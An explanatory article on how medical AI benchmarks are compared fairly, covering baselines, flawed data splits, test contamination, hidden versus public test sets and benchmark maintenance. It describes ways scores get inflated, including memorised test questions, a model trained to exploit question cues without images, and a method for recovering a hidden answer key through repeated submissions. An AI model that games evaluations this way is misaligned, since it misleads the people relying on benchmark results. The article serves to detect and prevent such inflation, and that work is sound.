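Saved answers let researchers compare a new model with one its provider has withdrawn, but the comparison may still be unfair. Suppose a new model scores 84% on a benchmark where the best published baseline scored 80%. The four-point gain may come from a better model, but it may also come from different test cases, more careful tuning or a more forgiving way of reading answers. Agrawal, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The evaluation illusion of large language models in medicine*, warn that such choices of data, tasks and metrics can lead to misleading conclusions.

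### What makes a baseline useful

A baseline needs a fixed test split, so that every later model is tested on the same cases. It also needs as much tuning as the models compared with it. Developers often try many settings for their own method but run the baseline only once, which can put their method ahead even if it is no better. Suppose two methods are equally good, and each one's score varies from setting to setting with a standard deviation of one percentage point. A team that tries 20 settings of its own method and keeps the best can expect to score about 1.9 points higher than a baseline run once. Choosing the setting on a validation set instead of the test split does not remove this advantage if some settings really are better, because nobody searched for the baseline's best setting.

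The answers to individual cases matter too. Stanford AIMS Lab's *SMMILE* benchmark has 111 problems that test whether models can learn from worked examples with medical images. Its page has a grid of how each of 16 models did on each problem, with 99% of the cells filled in.

A simple method is also worth including as a reference because it shows how hard the cases are. If 70% of the images in a skin cancer test show harmless moles, a program that always answers "mole" scores 70%, and a model that scores 75% has learned very little. Johnson and colleagues' logistic regression served a similar purpose for the intensive-care studies.

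### BenchX: nine methods under one protocol

*BenchX* (Zhou, Tan and colleagues, 2024) compared nine methods of vision-language pretraining for chest X-rays and measured how much unequal tuning had distorted research in this area. With these methods, a model first learns from X-rays paired with radiologists' reports, and researchers then adapt it to a particular task using labelled images. The original papers had used different training data, image preparation and final layers, so nobody could tell from the published scores which method was best.

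Zhou and colleagues pretrained the models on the same frontal images from the official training split of MIMIC-CXR, a set of more than 370,000 chest X-rays. They tested the models on nine public datasets that cover four tasks: classifying images, outlining abnormalities, writing reports and matching images to reports. They prepared the images the same way for every method and, for outlining and report writing, added the same network to each.

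For classification, the team also tried three small training techniques with every method: normalising the image features before the final layer, changing that layer's random starting values, and training it at a different speed from the rest of the model. Some earlier teams had gained an advantage from these techniques without drawing attention to them. Zhou and colleagues kept whatever worked best for each method, so all the methods had an equal chance to be tuned, though not all ended up with the same settings. This is fairer than using identical settings, which would favour whichever method they suited.

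ConVIRT, one of the earliest methods, benefited most visibly. The table shows some classification results as AUROC in percent, averaged over three runs. The headings give the percentage of labelled training images that each model could use.

| Method | NIH, 1% | NIH, 100% | VinDr, 1% | VinDr, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConVIRT | 77.0 | 84.2 | 88.1 | 90.9 |
| MedKLIP | 75.2 | 83.9 | 77.5 | 89.9 |
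| MedCLIP (transformer version) | 76.1 | 84.5 | 83.6 | 88.7 |
| M-FLAG | 66.5 | 84.0 | 69.2 | 86.6 |
| MGCA (ResNet version) | 73.2 | 83.5 | 84.5 | 90.6 |
| MGCA (transformer version) | 78.2 | 84.4 | 88.3 | 91.8 |
| MRM | 80.1 | 85.3 | 87.1 | 91.2 |

ConVIRT, the oldest method, beat the more recent MedKLIP in all four columns. It led by as much as 10.6 points on VinDr with 1% of the labels, but by only 1.0 point on VinDr and 0.3 on the NIH images with all the labels. The choice of method matters much less when labels are plentiful. On the NIH images, for example, the gap between the best and worst of ten tested versions shrank from 13.6 points to 1.8. MRM did best of all on the NIH images and the transformer version of MGCA did best on VinDr, whatever the number of labels.

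The two MGCA rows use the same pretraining method on two kinds of neural network, yet their scores differ by five points with 1% of the NIH labels. When a paper compares its own method on a transformer with someone else's on a ResNet, most of the difference in scores may therefore come from the network.

Zhou and colleagues could not retrain MedCLIP for BenchX because its training needs sentence labels that its developers have not published. They had to use the released model, which had been trained on other data, so ConVIRT's lead over MedCLIP is weaker evidence than its lead over MedKLIP. The restriction to frontal images may also have disadvantaged methods such as MRM, whose developers had used side views as well. BenchX is a good guide to which method learns most from the same images, but a hospital choosing between finished models would want to test the versions it can download.

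*Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?* (2025) compares 18 general-purpose and medical models from the same families on 144 diagnostic tasks and 72 question-answering tasks, both as released and after light fine-tuning. As released, the medical models generally did better. This limits how far BenchX's result extends, since specialised training can still give an advantage before anyone tunes the models. But the as-released scores also reflect training that the general-purpose models never had, and only the fine-tuned comparison lets both kinds of model adapt to the task.

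### Faulty splits and missing splits

BenchX relied on existing splits, which can be flawed. Abhishek, Jain and Hamarneh (2024), in *Investigating the Quality of DermaMNIST and Fitzpatrick17k Dermatological Image Datasets*, audited two popular skin image datasets. DermaMNIST's standard split leaks information from training to testing, and Fitzpatrick17k has no well-defined test set.

DermaMNIST contains smaller copies of 10,015 close-up images from an earlier dataset, HAM10000. The images show only 7,470 different lesions, because 1,956 lesions appear more than once, from different angles or at different magnifications. The split into training, validation and test sets did not keep images of the same lesion together, so 641 lesions appear in both the training and test sets, and 40 appear in all three. A model can classify these test images correctly by matching them to training images of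 the same lesion, so scores on this split may be too high.

The fault was hard to find because the release stores the images as one large array without file names, so Abhishek and colleagues had to ask the makers which image was in which part. The lesion numbers in HAM10000 were not entirely reliable either. The team used software to find the most similar pairs of images, checked them by eye, and found 18 pairs that showed the same lesion under two different numbers. In seven of those pairs, one image was in the training data and the other was in the evaluation data.

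For their corrected version, DermaMNIST-C, Abhishek and colleagues moved every image of an affected lesion into the training set. This removes the known leaks without discarding any images, but it makes the training set larger and the test set smaller. A model's score could therefore change because of the extra training images or the different test images, as well as because the leaks are gone. New models tested on DermaMNIST-C need to be compared with baselines from the same version, and the team produced some by running the original makers' public code on it three times.

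The audit also found an error in the baselines for larger images. DermaMNIST's baselines at 224 × 224 pixels used images enlarged from the 28 × 28 versions instead of shrunk from the 600 × 450 originals, so they had no more detail than the small ones. A new model that receives proper 224-pixel images would have an unfair advantage over a baseline listed at the same resolution. These problems may affect many papers, since the two papers describing MedMNIST, the collection that includes DermaMNIST, had 995 citations by November 2024.

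Fitzpatrick17k has 16,577 images, and the audit found duplicates and wrong labels in it as well. Because it lacks a well-defined test set, research teams have made their own splits, so their scores are not comparable. Suppose two teams each choose 20% of the images at random for testing. Each test set would have about 3,315 images, but the two would share only about 663. If the second team downloads the first team's trained model as a baseline, about 80% of the second team's test images will be outside the first team's test set. The model may have trained on those images, which would make the baseline look better than it is.

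Stanford's longitudinal health-record datasets avoid this by including one standard split, so teams that use it test their models on the same patients. A standard split still has to keep each patient's records together. DermaMNIST's split failed to do this for images of the same lesion. Users can check for this problem only if the makers explain how they divided the data, and Reinke and colleagues found that just 19% of the tasks in medical imaging competitions described their splitting strategy sufficiently. Entrants in a competition can still be compared because the organisers score them all on the same cases, but a team that later wants to use the data as a benchmark cannot tell whether patients, or only images, were kept apart.

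A published list of the cases in each part of the split should also identify the patient or lesion that each image belongs to, so that later teams can find mistakes in the split without writing to the people who made it.

### Testing newer models on *The Illusion of Readiness*

Even with a sound split, a team that adds a new model to an old study has to show that its setup reproduces the old results. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested six leading models on questions that combine text with medical images. They also changed the questions to test whether high scores reflected an understanding of the images. The table gives GPT-5's results from the preprint. In the last row, the new image makes a formerly wrong option correct, so a model that reads the image should change its answer.

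| Change to the questions | Questions | GPT-5 before | GPT-5 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image removed | 1,141 from *JAMA* | 86.6% | 82.9% |
| Image removed | 743 from NEJM | 80.9% | 67.6% |
| Image removed where doctors agreed it was necessary | 175 from NEJM | 66.3% | 37.7% |
| Options reordered, image kept | The same 175 | 66.3% | 70.9% |
| All four wrong options replaced with irrelevant ones, image kept | The same 175 | 66.3% | 90.9% |
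| Image replaced with one that fits a wrong option | 40 from NEJM | 83.3% | 51.7% |

The runs without images are also useful baselines. A new model that scores 83% on the *JAMA* questions has only matched GPT-5's score without the images. On the 175 questions that need an image, GPT-5 scored 37.7% without one, compared with 20% for random guessing, which suggests that it used other clues or had memorized some of the answers.

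Gu and colleagues combined five kinds of stress test into a robustness score. They gave each model a fragility value between 0 and 1 on each test, subtracted each value from 1 and averaged the results. A model can therefore have high accuracy and a low robustness score, or the reverse.

One of the study's baselines is not strictly comparable with the others. Most models' NEJM scores cover the 743 questions left after the team removed those that had triggered content filters, but DeepSeek-VL2's 33.2%, listed in the same column, covers all 947. DeepSeek-VL2 is so far behind that its rank would hardly change, but the same mismatch between two models with close scores could change which one appeared to lead.

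In June 2026, an outsider used the study's released code to test newer models and reported a score of 79 out of 100 for GPT-5.5 Pro, compared with 69 for the earlier best. The rerun covered only public data because the release did not include the journal cases. All five tests behind the preprint's robustness score use questions from *NEJM* or *JAMA*, so the 79 cannot be a robustness score as the preprint defines it. It measures how well the model did on the public material, and the rerun did not test whether newer models still guess when the journal images are missing.

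The preprint also does not directly report the figure of 69. Its best accuracies on the public question sets were 67.9% on VQA-RAD, 60.1% on PMC-VQA and 87.4% on OmniMedVQA, and GPT-5 averaged 71.4% over the three. A ten-point rise is good evidence of progress if the old and new models were run with the same code on the same questions, but weaker evidence if the 69 came from another version of the study or another set of questions. GPT-5.5 Pro may also have had more computing time per answer than the standard models in the original comparison.

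Outside researchers can settle most of these doubts by first rerunning an older model that has a published score. GPT-5's published score on VQA-RAD, a set of questions about radiology images, corresponds to 306 correct answers out of 451. If GPT-5 again gets about 306 with the researchers' own setup, a newer model's higher score is probably a real improvement. If GPT-5 gets 330, much of the newer model's apparent improvement comes from the setup.

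Scores from different harnesses cannot replace this check. On Inspect Evals' *VQA-RAD*, the UK AI Security Institute's version of the test, GPT-5.2 scores 68.3%, or 308 of the 451 questions. This is two more than GPT-5's 306, but the difference is not a reliable measure of progress between the two models. The UK version requires an exact match for yes-or-no questions and uses a grader model for the rest, and a slightly stricter or more lenient rule could easily change the marking of more than two answers. According to the documentation, its results are also not directly comparable with the dataset's 2018 baselines.

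### Medmarks: many models under the same rules

Another solution is for one team to run all the models itself. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) collected 30 public benchmarks and evaluated 61 language models in 71 configurations. The suite has grown quickly from the 20 benchmarks and 46 models described in Sophont's *Medmarks v0.1, a new LLM benchmark suite of medical tasks*. A public leaderboard shows the results, and the team plans to add new models as they appear.

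*Medmarks* tested all the models on the part of the suite that software can score automatically, including multiple-choice exams and medical calculations. It also tested twelve configurations on the open-ended part, where grader models score the answers. The code page gives commands for running the whole suite or a single benchmark on any model with a compatible connection, including one on the user's own computer. A developer can therefore run a new model and one of the published baselines, and then compare them.

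Medmarks standardises several of the steps that make published scores hard to compare:

- **Prompts.** The team used each benchmark's original prompt if it had one, then a widely used community prompt, and wrote its own only as a last resort.
- **Reading answers.** One program accepts the letter of an option, its exact text or both. Smaller and medically trained models were more likely to ignore the requested format, and even GPT-5.1 sometimes wrote a paragraph instead of a short answer.
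- **Graders.** GPT-5 mini and a second model from another company grade almost all the open-ended benchmarks.
- **Order of options.** Most multiple-choice tests run three times, once in the original order and twice with the options shuffled.

On M-ARC, a set of 100 questions designed to catch inflexible reasoning, Grok 4's highest and lowest scores were 11 points apart when the order was shuffled and 2 points when it stayed the same. A published baseline that used a single order could therefore be several points too high or too low for such a model.

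Using the same rules for every model can make results harder to compare with those published elsewhere. Warner and colleagues graded HealthBench with the cheaper GPT-5 mini instead of GPT-4.1, so their scores should not be compared with OpenAI's.

The models also had different amounts of computation. Warner and colleagues ran the leading commercial models at their default settings, which meant high reasoning effort for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, medium for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and no extended reasoning for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gemini came first on the automatically scored tasks, but it and Grok 4 cost about ten times as much per question as the other commercial models. The comparison is fair for someone who will use the defaults, but it does not show which model would score highest with equal effort. Each answer was also limited to about 32,000 tokens (pieces of words), and one open model, MiroThinker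 1.5 30B, reached that limit in 13% of its evaluations.

Medmarks ranks models by mean win rate. A win rate is generally the share of comparisons that a model wins against the others in the pool, so it depends on which models are in the pool. A model that beats six of ten rivals has a win rate of 60%. If the leaderboard adds five stronger models, the rate falls to 40% even though the model's answers are the same. A new model's win rate can therefore be compared with an old one only if both are calculated in the same pool. Accuracy on a single benchmark does not depend on which other models are tested.

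Win rates can be confusing even within one paper. The paper's text reports that medical training raised the win rate from 0.517 for Ling Flash 2.0 to 0.552 for the resulting model, AntAngelMed, but a table gives 0.487 and 0.489. The gain is either 0.035, which would be notable, or 0.002, which is close to nothing. Rankings also depend on the choice of tasks. Gemini 3 Pro Preview led the automatically scored part but came eighth of the 12 configurations in the open-ended part.

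Medmarks also inherits the weaknesses of its sources. Warner and colleagues noticed that some newer models correct poor reference answers, and a scoring program may then mark the better answer wrong. Most of the benchmarks are still single questions with single answers, and none tests images. On some, models have little room left to improve. In September, Bruce (2026) reported in *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* that a model called Darwin had scored 100% on MedQA, one of the suite's exam sets. A later model cannot score higher than that baseline, even if it is better.

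The suite also inherits the licences of its datasets. Its code has the permissive MIT licence, but the code page lists no licence for four of the 30 datasets or for the current version of a fifth. Another, MedExQA, does not allow commercial use. A company that wants to reproduce the overall ranking would have to resolve these licensing issues first or leave those datasets out, and leaving them out would change the win rates.

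Readers also need to know which version of the suite produced a score. The paper reports 19 automatically scored benchmarks, while the code page lists 18. The page also omits MeQSum, which the paper includes among the datasets with training data. A team that runs the current code may not be running the same tests that produced the paper's tables, so it should rerun the baselines instead of copying the published scores.

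Medmarks avoids access problems by using only public datasets, but this leaves out many real hospital records. Harvard Medical School's *BRIDGE (Benchmarking Large Language Models for Understanding Real-world Clinical Practice Text)* (2025) is broader, with 87 tasks based on clinical text in nine languages. Its leaderboard covered 107 models by April 2026. Some of the datasets have access restrictions, so the team also maintains BRIDGE-Open, a separate leaderboard for the tasks whose data anyone can download. A developer can use it to compare a new setup with published baselines before applying for the restricted records.

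## Should test questions and answers be public?

Darwin's perfect score on MedQA may reflect medical knowledge, but MedQA's questions and answers have been online for years and may also have been in the model's training data. Such contamination can raise a score without making the model better at medicine. Benchmark makers can guard against it by keeping the test hidden, but then nobody outside the team can check the questions for wrong answers or for wording that reveals the answer.

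Publishing all of a test's questions and answers can help correct experts' mistakes. If five doctors write 1,000 questions, some of their answers will be wrong and others will go out of date, and thousands of users are likely to spot errors that the five missed. Readers can also judge whether the questions resemble real medical work.

The case for withholding test questions and answers is that nobody can undo a release. Developers train language models on much of the public web, and even a careful developer may fail to filter out every copy of a test. Developers who can see the test can also tune to it without training on its cases, by choosing the prompt or training recipe that scores best.

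### How scans travel between public datasets

Test scans get into training data, just as exam questions do. Researchers often build large training sets by merging public datasets, some of which already combine several others. In *Dataset Collections* (November 2026), Kirchhoff, Roy and colleagues gathered 564,885 three-dimensional scans from 1,034 public datasets and found 118,487 pairs of duplicates.

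The team looked for duplicate scans with an image fingerprint, known as a perceptual hash, because checksums would have missed any copies that someone had converted or recompressed. A program shrinks each scan to a grid of 16 × 16 × 16 cells, finds the median brightness, and records whether each of the 4,096 cells is brighter or darker than the median. Two scans count as duplicates if their fingerprints differ in at most 100 cells, or about 2.4%. Changing the file format or cutting off the brightest values usually leaves the fingerprint almost the same.

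This method found 56,051 pairs, including 44,727 that matched in every cell. The team found the other 62,436 by adapting the method to particular datasets and by tracing overlaps by hand.

Scans can be reused through a chain of datasets. LiTS, a set of liver scans, overlaps with another dataset, MSD03. AbdomenCT-1K includes these scans, CT-ORG also includes LiTS, and AbdomenAtlas 1.1 later incorporated both collections. A team that trains on AbdomenAtlas 1.1 and tests on LiTS could therefore be testing on its own training scans. DermaMNIST's makers could have found its repeated lesions because the leak was within one dataset, but no single team is responsible for checking a chain like this. Kirchhoff and colleagues found overlaps in 136 of 253 datasets, counting the 782 datasets from the OpenNeuro archive as one, and 107 of those 136 formed a single connected cluster.

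The number of pairs overstates the duplication, because one scan that appears in five datasets produces ten pairs. Removing the extra copies would shrink the collection by only 7.2%, to 524,250 scans.

The count is still a lower bound, because cropping, rotating or flipping a scan can change its fingerprint enough to hide the match. When the team checked 5,000 pairs by hand, 989 of the 1,000 flagged pairs were true duplicates, but so were 974 of the 4,000 unflagged ones. The strict threshold therefore missed many duplicates. Many of these were different reconstructions of one scan, or images taken at different stages as a contrast dye spread. The miss rate does not apply to scans in general, because each unflagged pair consisted of a scan and its nearest candidate.

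Kirchhoff and colleagues did not measure how much the duplicates raise anyone's score. Their study supports withholding new test scans, since published scans clearly spread. But hiding a test does little good if its scans are already public, and outsiders could not then detect the overlap. Organisers can check for it without releasing the hidden scans, by computing the scans' fingerprints locally and comparing them with the about 526,000 fingerprints that Kirchhoff's team has put online.

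### Testing a language model's memory

Outsiders cannot search the training data of most commercial language models, so they test what the models have memorized. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, showed twelve models only the answer options of 2,576 exam questions and asked them to write each missing question. The questions came from MedQA, MedMCQA (Indian entrance exams) and MedBullets (practice cases for US exams). Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, judged whether each attempt tested the same knowledge as the original.

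The best model reconstructed 26.8% of the questions and the weakest 9.3%. On average, the models correctly answered 88.4% of the questions they could reconstruct and 81.0% of the others. When the researchers removed the options and asked for free-text answers, the gap grew from 7.4 to 14.5 percentage points.

Some of this gap may come from memorization, but some questions are easier both to answer and to guess from their options. Either way, the gap has little effect on the total score, since losing a 7.4-point advantage on 26.8% of the questions would lower a model's overall accuracy by about two points.

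That calculation assumes that a model has no advantage on questions it can't reconstruct, which may be too generous. *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025) tested models on medical question sets they had been fine-tuned on, and the models could regenerate only 14% to 21% of the answer options that had been removed. A model can therefore fail to recite part of a question it has trained on.

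Two other checks found almost no contamination. *MedFact* (2025), a benchmark of Chinese medical texts, gave models the first half of each text and compared their continuations with the real one. The overlap was negligible, which the paper takes as strong evidence that the models had not seen the texts before. *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering* (2026) used a quiz in which a model picks the original exam question from several paraphrases. The quiz normally names the dataset to prompt the model's memory, but the Polish set had no established name, so the paper advises caution about the result. Neither finding is much evidence about contamination in a test as widely copied as MedQA.

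Work on medical image questions started later. *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks* (2026) presents what its researchers believe is the first controlled audit of contamination in medical image benchmarks. An earlier audit of twelve models covered only general image benchmarks.

### What the perfect MedQA score means

The 100% that Bruce reported for Darwin in September came from 660 questions. Darwin's developer, OpenEvidence, makes an AI reference tool for doctors. According to TechTarget's *OpenEvidence launches 4 medical AI models*, Claude Fable 5 scored 99.7% on the same test, Gemini 3.7 Flash 99.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol 99.1%. These scores correspond to two, five and six wrong answers. Chance could easily explain Darwin's two-question lead over Claude.

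Darwin made no errors on 660 questions, so its true error rate on similar questions is probably below 0.5%. The result also confirms that MedQA can no longer distinguish between the strongest models. It cannot show whether Darwin was trained on the questions, because a model could score 100% either by applying medical knowledge or by reproducing memorized answers.

How suspicious Darwin's score looks depends partly on which questions OpenEvidence used. MedQA's standard test has 1,273 questions, and the best of the 14 models that Nananukul and Kejriwal tested on all of them scored 94.7%. All the models in their main comparison missed the same twelve questions. If OpenEvidence had drawn its 660 questions at random, they would include about six of those twelve, and Darwin would have had to give the recorded answer to each. A stronger model might do that if the recorded answers are right, but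 if some are wrong, memory is a more likely explanation than skill. This reason for suspicion would not apply if OpenEvidence used a version with the faulty questions removed. The rivals' scores of over 99% would fit such a version, though the rivals are also different models from the ones in the earlier study.

OpenEvidence has raised the same doubt about its competitors. When a study found that general-purpose models beat specialist medical ones, the company objected that other models "have seen the questions–and answers" (Kucharski, *Benchmark bickering*). The objection was reasonable, and it applies equally to Darwin.

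New questions are a better check for contamination. *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models on 4 Spanish Health Professions* (García-Hidalgo and Campos Pavón, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 and the Claude 4.5 family on the January 2026 exams for specialist training in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy. The models came out before the exams, so they had probably not trained on the questions. The best result was 795 of 839 questions, or 94.8%. Language models can evidently do very well on medical exams without contamination. That makes it more plausible that Darwin's score did not come from contamination, but does not rule contamination out. Outsiders could test Darwin on new questions too, although OpenEvidence currently limits access to partner institutions and researchers.

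High scores also depend on the multiple-choice format. Nananukul and Kejriwal found that average accuracy across the three exam sets fell from 82.3% to 50.9% when they removed the answer options.

### What outsiders found in open questions

Striking evidence for release comes from a Stanford team that favours private benchmarks. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) trained a model that took first place on ReXVQA, a benchmark of questions about chest X-rays, without being given any X-rays. The model beat the leading commercial models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average.

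The researchers started with Qwen2.5-3B, a small text-only language model. It was released about nine months before ReXVQA, so its original training is unlikely to have included the benchmark. They then trained it on 100,000 of ReXVQA's public questions with the images removed. The table shows how they used each part of the benchmark. The size of the private part is estimated from the approximate total.

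| Part of ReXVQA | Questions | Access | Use in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 572,952 | Public | 100,000 questions taught the model the benchmark's patterns |
| Validation | 40,878 | Public | No reported use |
| Public test | 40,826 | Public | Scoring |
| Private test | About 41,000 | Hidden | Scoring on questions the model could not have memorised |

The model learned which answers tend to go with which wording. For example, if the right answer to questions about the position of a feeding tube is nearly always "correctly placed", a model that learns this pattern will get most of them right without using the image. Real cues may be much harder to notice, and Asadi and colleagues argue that people can't find them all by reading the questions.

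The researchers needed the public questions to train the model and the private ones to counter the objection that it had memorised the test. The result therefore supports releasing part of a benchmark and hiding the rest. It also shows a weakness of secrecy, since the hidden questions contained the same cues as the public ones.

The comparison with radiologists is less impressive than it sounds, because the model had practised on 100,000 questions from the same source and the radiologists had not. But such practice should not be enough to outscore radiologists on a test of reading X-rays.

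Asadi and colleagues tested four commercial models on six image and video benchmarks without showing them the images or videos. On average, the models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy. Telling Gemini 3 Pro the benchmark's name raised its accuracy on two of the medical benchmarks. The team suspects that the name helps models recall a dataset's patterns, and perhaps test questions that have leaked.

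As a remedy, Asadi and colleagues remove every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. This left only 240 of the 1,042 questions in MicroVQA, a set about microscope images, and GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 15.4%. The procedure probably removes too much. MicroVQA's questions have five options, so the procedure would remove about 49% of them even if three models guessed at random. GPT-5.1's new score is also below the 20% expected from guessing, partly because the procedure removed the questions it had guessed correctly. Asadi and colleagues acknowledge that the remaining questions are useful only for comparing the models used to filter them.

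Publishing the answers also lets outsiders check the answer key. In the study by Nananukul and Kejriwal, all twelve models missed the same 107 of 3,076 questions. On 94 of these, at least eight models chose the same alternative to the recorded answer. One question asks whether the Barthel index, a scale of how well patients manage daily activities, is enough on its own to measure outcomes after a stroke. The recorded answer is yes, but all twelve models answered no.

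The researchers had a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, review the 107 difficult questions and another 445 on which the four leading models disagreed. It judged the recorded answer wrong, outdated or ambiguous for 65 of the first group and 60 of the second. Models can share the same mistake, and no doctor reviewed these questions, so the 125 are candidates for correction. Removing them did not change the ranking of the twelve models, but it would matter to a developer who compares a model's score with the human benchmark. If the test were hidden, outsiders would see only the lower scores and could not tell whether the models or the answer key were wrong.

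### How hidden tests work

Competition organisers use two main methods to score models on a hidden test. In one, called result submission, each team downloads the test images without the reference answers and sends back its model's predictions. The team can look at the images and could even label them by hand.

With code submission, the images stay hidden too. The team packs its model and software into a container, a bundle that runs the same way on different computers. The organisers run the container on their own machine, ideally with no internet connection so that it can't send the images out. Their evaluation harness compares the predictions with the reference answers, and the team receives only its score. Reinke and colleagues found that result submission accounted for more than 70% of competition tasks each year until 2021. By 2023, 75% of tasks required teams to submit code or an algorithm.

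Code submission still requires hospitals to give their scans to the organisers. MedPerf, an open-source platform from the engineering consortium MLCommons, avoids this by sending the models to the hospitals. The benchmark's organisers define the task and supply programs for preparing the data and computing the score. Each hospital prepares its scans and reference labels, downloads the models, and runs them on its own computers. It then decides whether to send the scores to a central server. A secure research environment also runs code where the data is held, but usually at one host, while MedPerf can run the same test at many hospitals.

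This design lets patients' scans stay where they are, and separate scores for each hospital can show that a model works well in one and badly in another. However, each hospital has to provide computers, staff time and expert labels. Errors are also harder to find, because a wrong label lowers the score in the same way as a wrong prediction, and even the benchmark's organisers cannot look at the scans to tell which occurred.

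### Where hidden tests fall short

Users of a hidden test have to trust its organisers to label the cases correctly, run every model in the same way and keep the answers from favoured teams. Trusting them is harder when they have their own model to promote. In 2025, for example, Microsoft held SDBench's 56 hidden cases and announced results for a diagnostic system it had developed itself. An independent organisation would be a better choice, though it would need funding.

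The server can also close. Reinke and colleagues found that only 31% of competitions accepted submissions after they officially ended. In the others, later teams cannot compare a new model with the published baselines on the same cases unless the organisers release the test.

Researchers may avoid the server even if it stays open. MedMCQA publishes no answers for its test set and scores entries only through a leaderboard. Nananukul and Kejriwal therefore used 1,000 questions from the public validation set, as an earlier study had done. Even if the test answers have stayed secret, that did not protect these results from contamination.

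Confidential commercial models are a more serious problem. As with MIMIC records, the organisers have to send the hidden questions to the company's servers and rely on its promise not to keep them. A company that kept the questions wouldn't need the reference answers, since its own doctors could work them out. With MedPerf, a hospital would have to send patients' scans to an outside company, which the platform was meant to avoid.

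Scores can also leak information. Suppose a hidden test has 100 yes-or-no cases and the server reports exact accuracy. A team can submit one set of answers, then change one answer and resubmit. If the score rises by one point, the new answer is right, and if it falls, the old one was. After about 100 submissions, the team has the whole answer key. Code submission does not prevent this if the cases always arrive in the same order. Many medical tests are small enough for this to work. The competitions that Reinke and colleagues studied had a median of 102 test cases.

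Honest teams can benefit from repeated submissions too. If a team submits 20 versions that would each get 80% of cases right in the long run, the best of their scores on the same 100-case test could be about seven points too high. Versions of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so the advantage is usually smaller. Organisers can limit the number of submissions, round the scores, or use a second hidden set for the final ranking. MIDI-B, the de-identification competition, allowed only one submission in its final test.

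Re-tests have already caused a public dispute. NOHARM, a benchmark from researchers at Stanford, Harvard and the ARISE network, uses 1,100 real clinical cases to measure harm to patients. Fortune (2026) reported that the product Doximity Ask came first in July. OpenEvidence, a competitor, contested that score, and its chief executive, Daniel Nadler, said that a rigorous study would not let "AIs with perfect memories" ask for re-tests. A second run gives an advantage only if the company kept the cases or learned something from the first result, and there may be good reasons for a re-test, such as a technical fault. Organisers could make such disputes easier to resolve by publishing the date, reason and score of every run.

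### Publishing some cases and hiding the rest

Publishing some test cases and hiding the rest keeps many of the benefits of both approaches. Outsiders can check the public cases for wrong answers and wording that gives away the answer, while the hidden cases give a score that is harder to inflate. The organisers should keep each patient's cases together and divide them at random so that the two parts are equally hard.

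Comparing a model's scores on public and hidden questions can serve as a test for contamination. Suppose a benchmark has 500 public and 500 hidden questions, and a model answers 92% of the public ones correctly but only 84% of the hidden ones. The standard error of the eight-point gap is about two points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With only 100 hidden questions, the standard error would be nearly four points and the evidence much weaker. In both cases, the gap could come from training on the public questions or from tuning to them.

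Comparing a model's scores on public and withheld tasks can't reliably show whether it has seen the public ones if the two sets differ in kind. VirtualTrialHarness will withhold tasks drawn from internal hospital forms, while its public tasks come from published studies. A model that does worse on the withheld tasks may have seen the public ones before, or the internal forms may be harder.

Organisers can also mix a few specially altered samples into a test before releasing it publicly, as in DyePack, a method cited in *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks*. A model that trained on the test learns to respond to these samples in a recognisable way, so organisers can identify it without inspecting its training data.

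Hidden cases don't stay secret forever, particularly if organisers send them to commercial models. Nananukul and Kejriwal recommend keeping a private set, releasing new questions on a fixed schedule, and reporting separate scores for questions newer than a model's training data. They also suggest showing models each new question's answer options before release and rewriting the question if several models can reconstruct it.

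For most medical benchmarks, it is best to publish a large random sample with its answers, hide the rest for a fixed period, and release the hidden cases when a new set replaces them. Outsiders would have to wait to check the hidden cases, but they could then correct the answer key and recompute the old scores from saved model answers. Benchmarks built on patient records can follow the same schedule under controlled access. Where hospitals cannot release their scans at all, as with many MedPerf tests, a second group of doctors can relabel a random sample on site and publish how often they disagree with the reference answers.

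## Who keeps a released benchmark correct and available?

When outsiders or a second group of doctors find wrong answers in a benchmark, someone has to correct the published files and tell their users. Often no one is assigned to do this. Chen and colleagues found no clear maintenance plan for 80% of the medical benchmarks they scored.

Maintaining a benchmark is mostly routine work. A benchmark needs a permanent identifier, usually a DOI (digital object identifier), which still leads to the dataset if its web page moves. Each release needs a version number and a note of what changed, and each file needs a checksum. The maintainers also have to check reports of wrong labels and respond to patients or hospitals who want a case removed. This requires a named person or institution, and funding that may have to continue after the grant that paid for the benchmark ends.

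### How corrected labels change a score

MedCalc-Bench tests whether language models can calculate a clinical score, such as one for pneumonia severity, from a patient's notes. Its developers used GPT-4 to extract the facts from each note and scripts to compute the reference answers. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) audited the 1,047 test questions in version 1.0, which had passed peer review at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

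Some of the errors were obvious. In one case, GPT-4 had apparently mistaken a patient's haemoglobin of 17.1 g/dL for albumin, which cannot reach that level. The notes contained no albumin value, so the question could not be answered, but the benchmark listed −2.75 as the answer.

Ye and colleagues had five runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro recompute each answer without seeing the published one. They accepted a new label if at least four runs agreed, or if three agreed and another came close. This gave them labels for 887 questions. The new label differed from the old one by more than 5% on 220 of these, and another 66 were labeled as having no answer. These 286 questions make up 27% of the full test.

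Three physicians then recomputed 50 of the most disputed answers, in most cases without seeing either label. They agreed with the new label on 37 and the original on 10. This is good evidence that the new labels are better, though not that they are all correct.

Ye and colleagues also graded the same answers from four leading models against both sets of labels. The models scored between 62.5% and 69.4% on the 887 questions with the original labels, and 16 to 23 percentage points higher with the corrected ones. Up to 7.4 points of the rise could come from the 66 unanswerable questions, because a model that declined to answer got no credit under the original labels.

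The corrected scores may be somewhat too high. A language model produced most of the new labels, and the models under test may make the same mistakes. The 887 questions also exclude 160 on which the five runs did not agree, and these are probably harder than the rest.

Wrong labels also harm models trained on them. Ye and colleagues trained two copies of a small model, Qwen3-8B, identically except for the labels. Late in training, the copy trained on recomputed labels averaged 51.9% on the 50 questions that physicians had answered, compared with 38.4% for the copy trained on the original labels.

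### Naming the version

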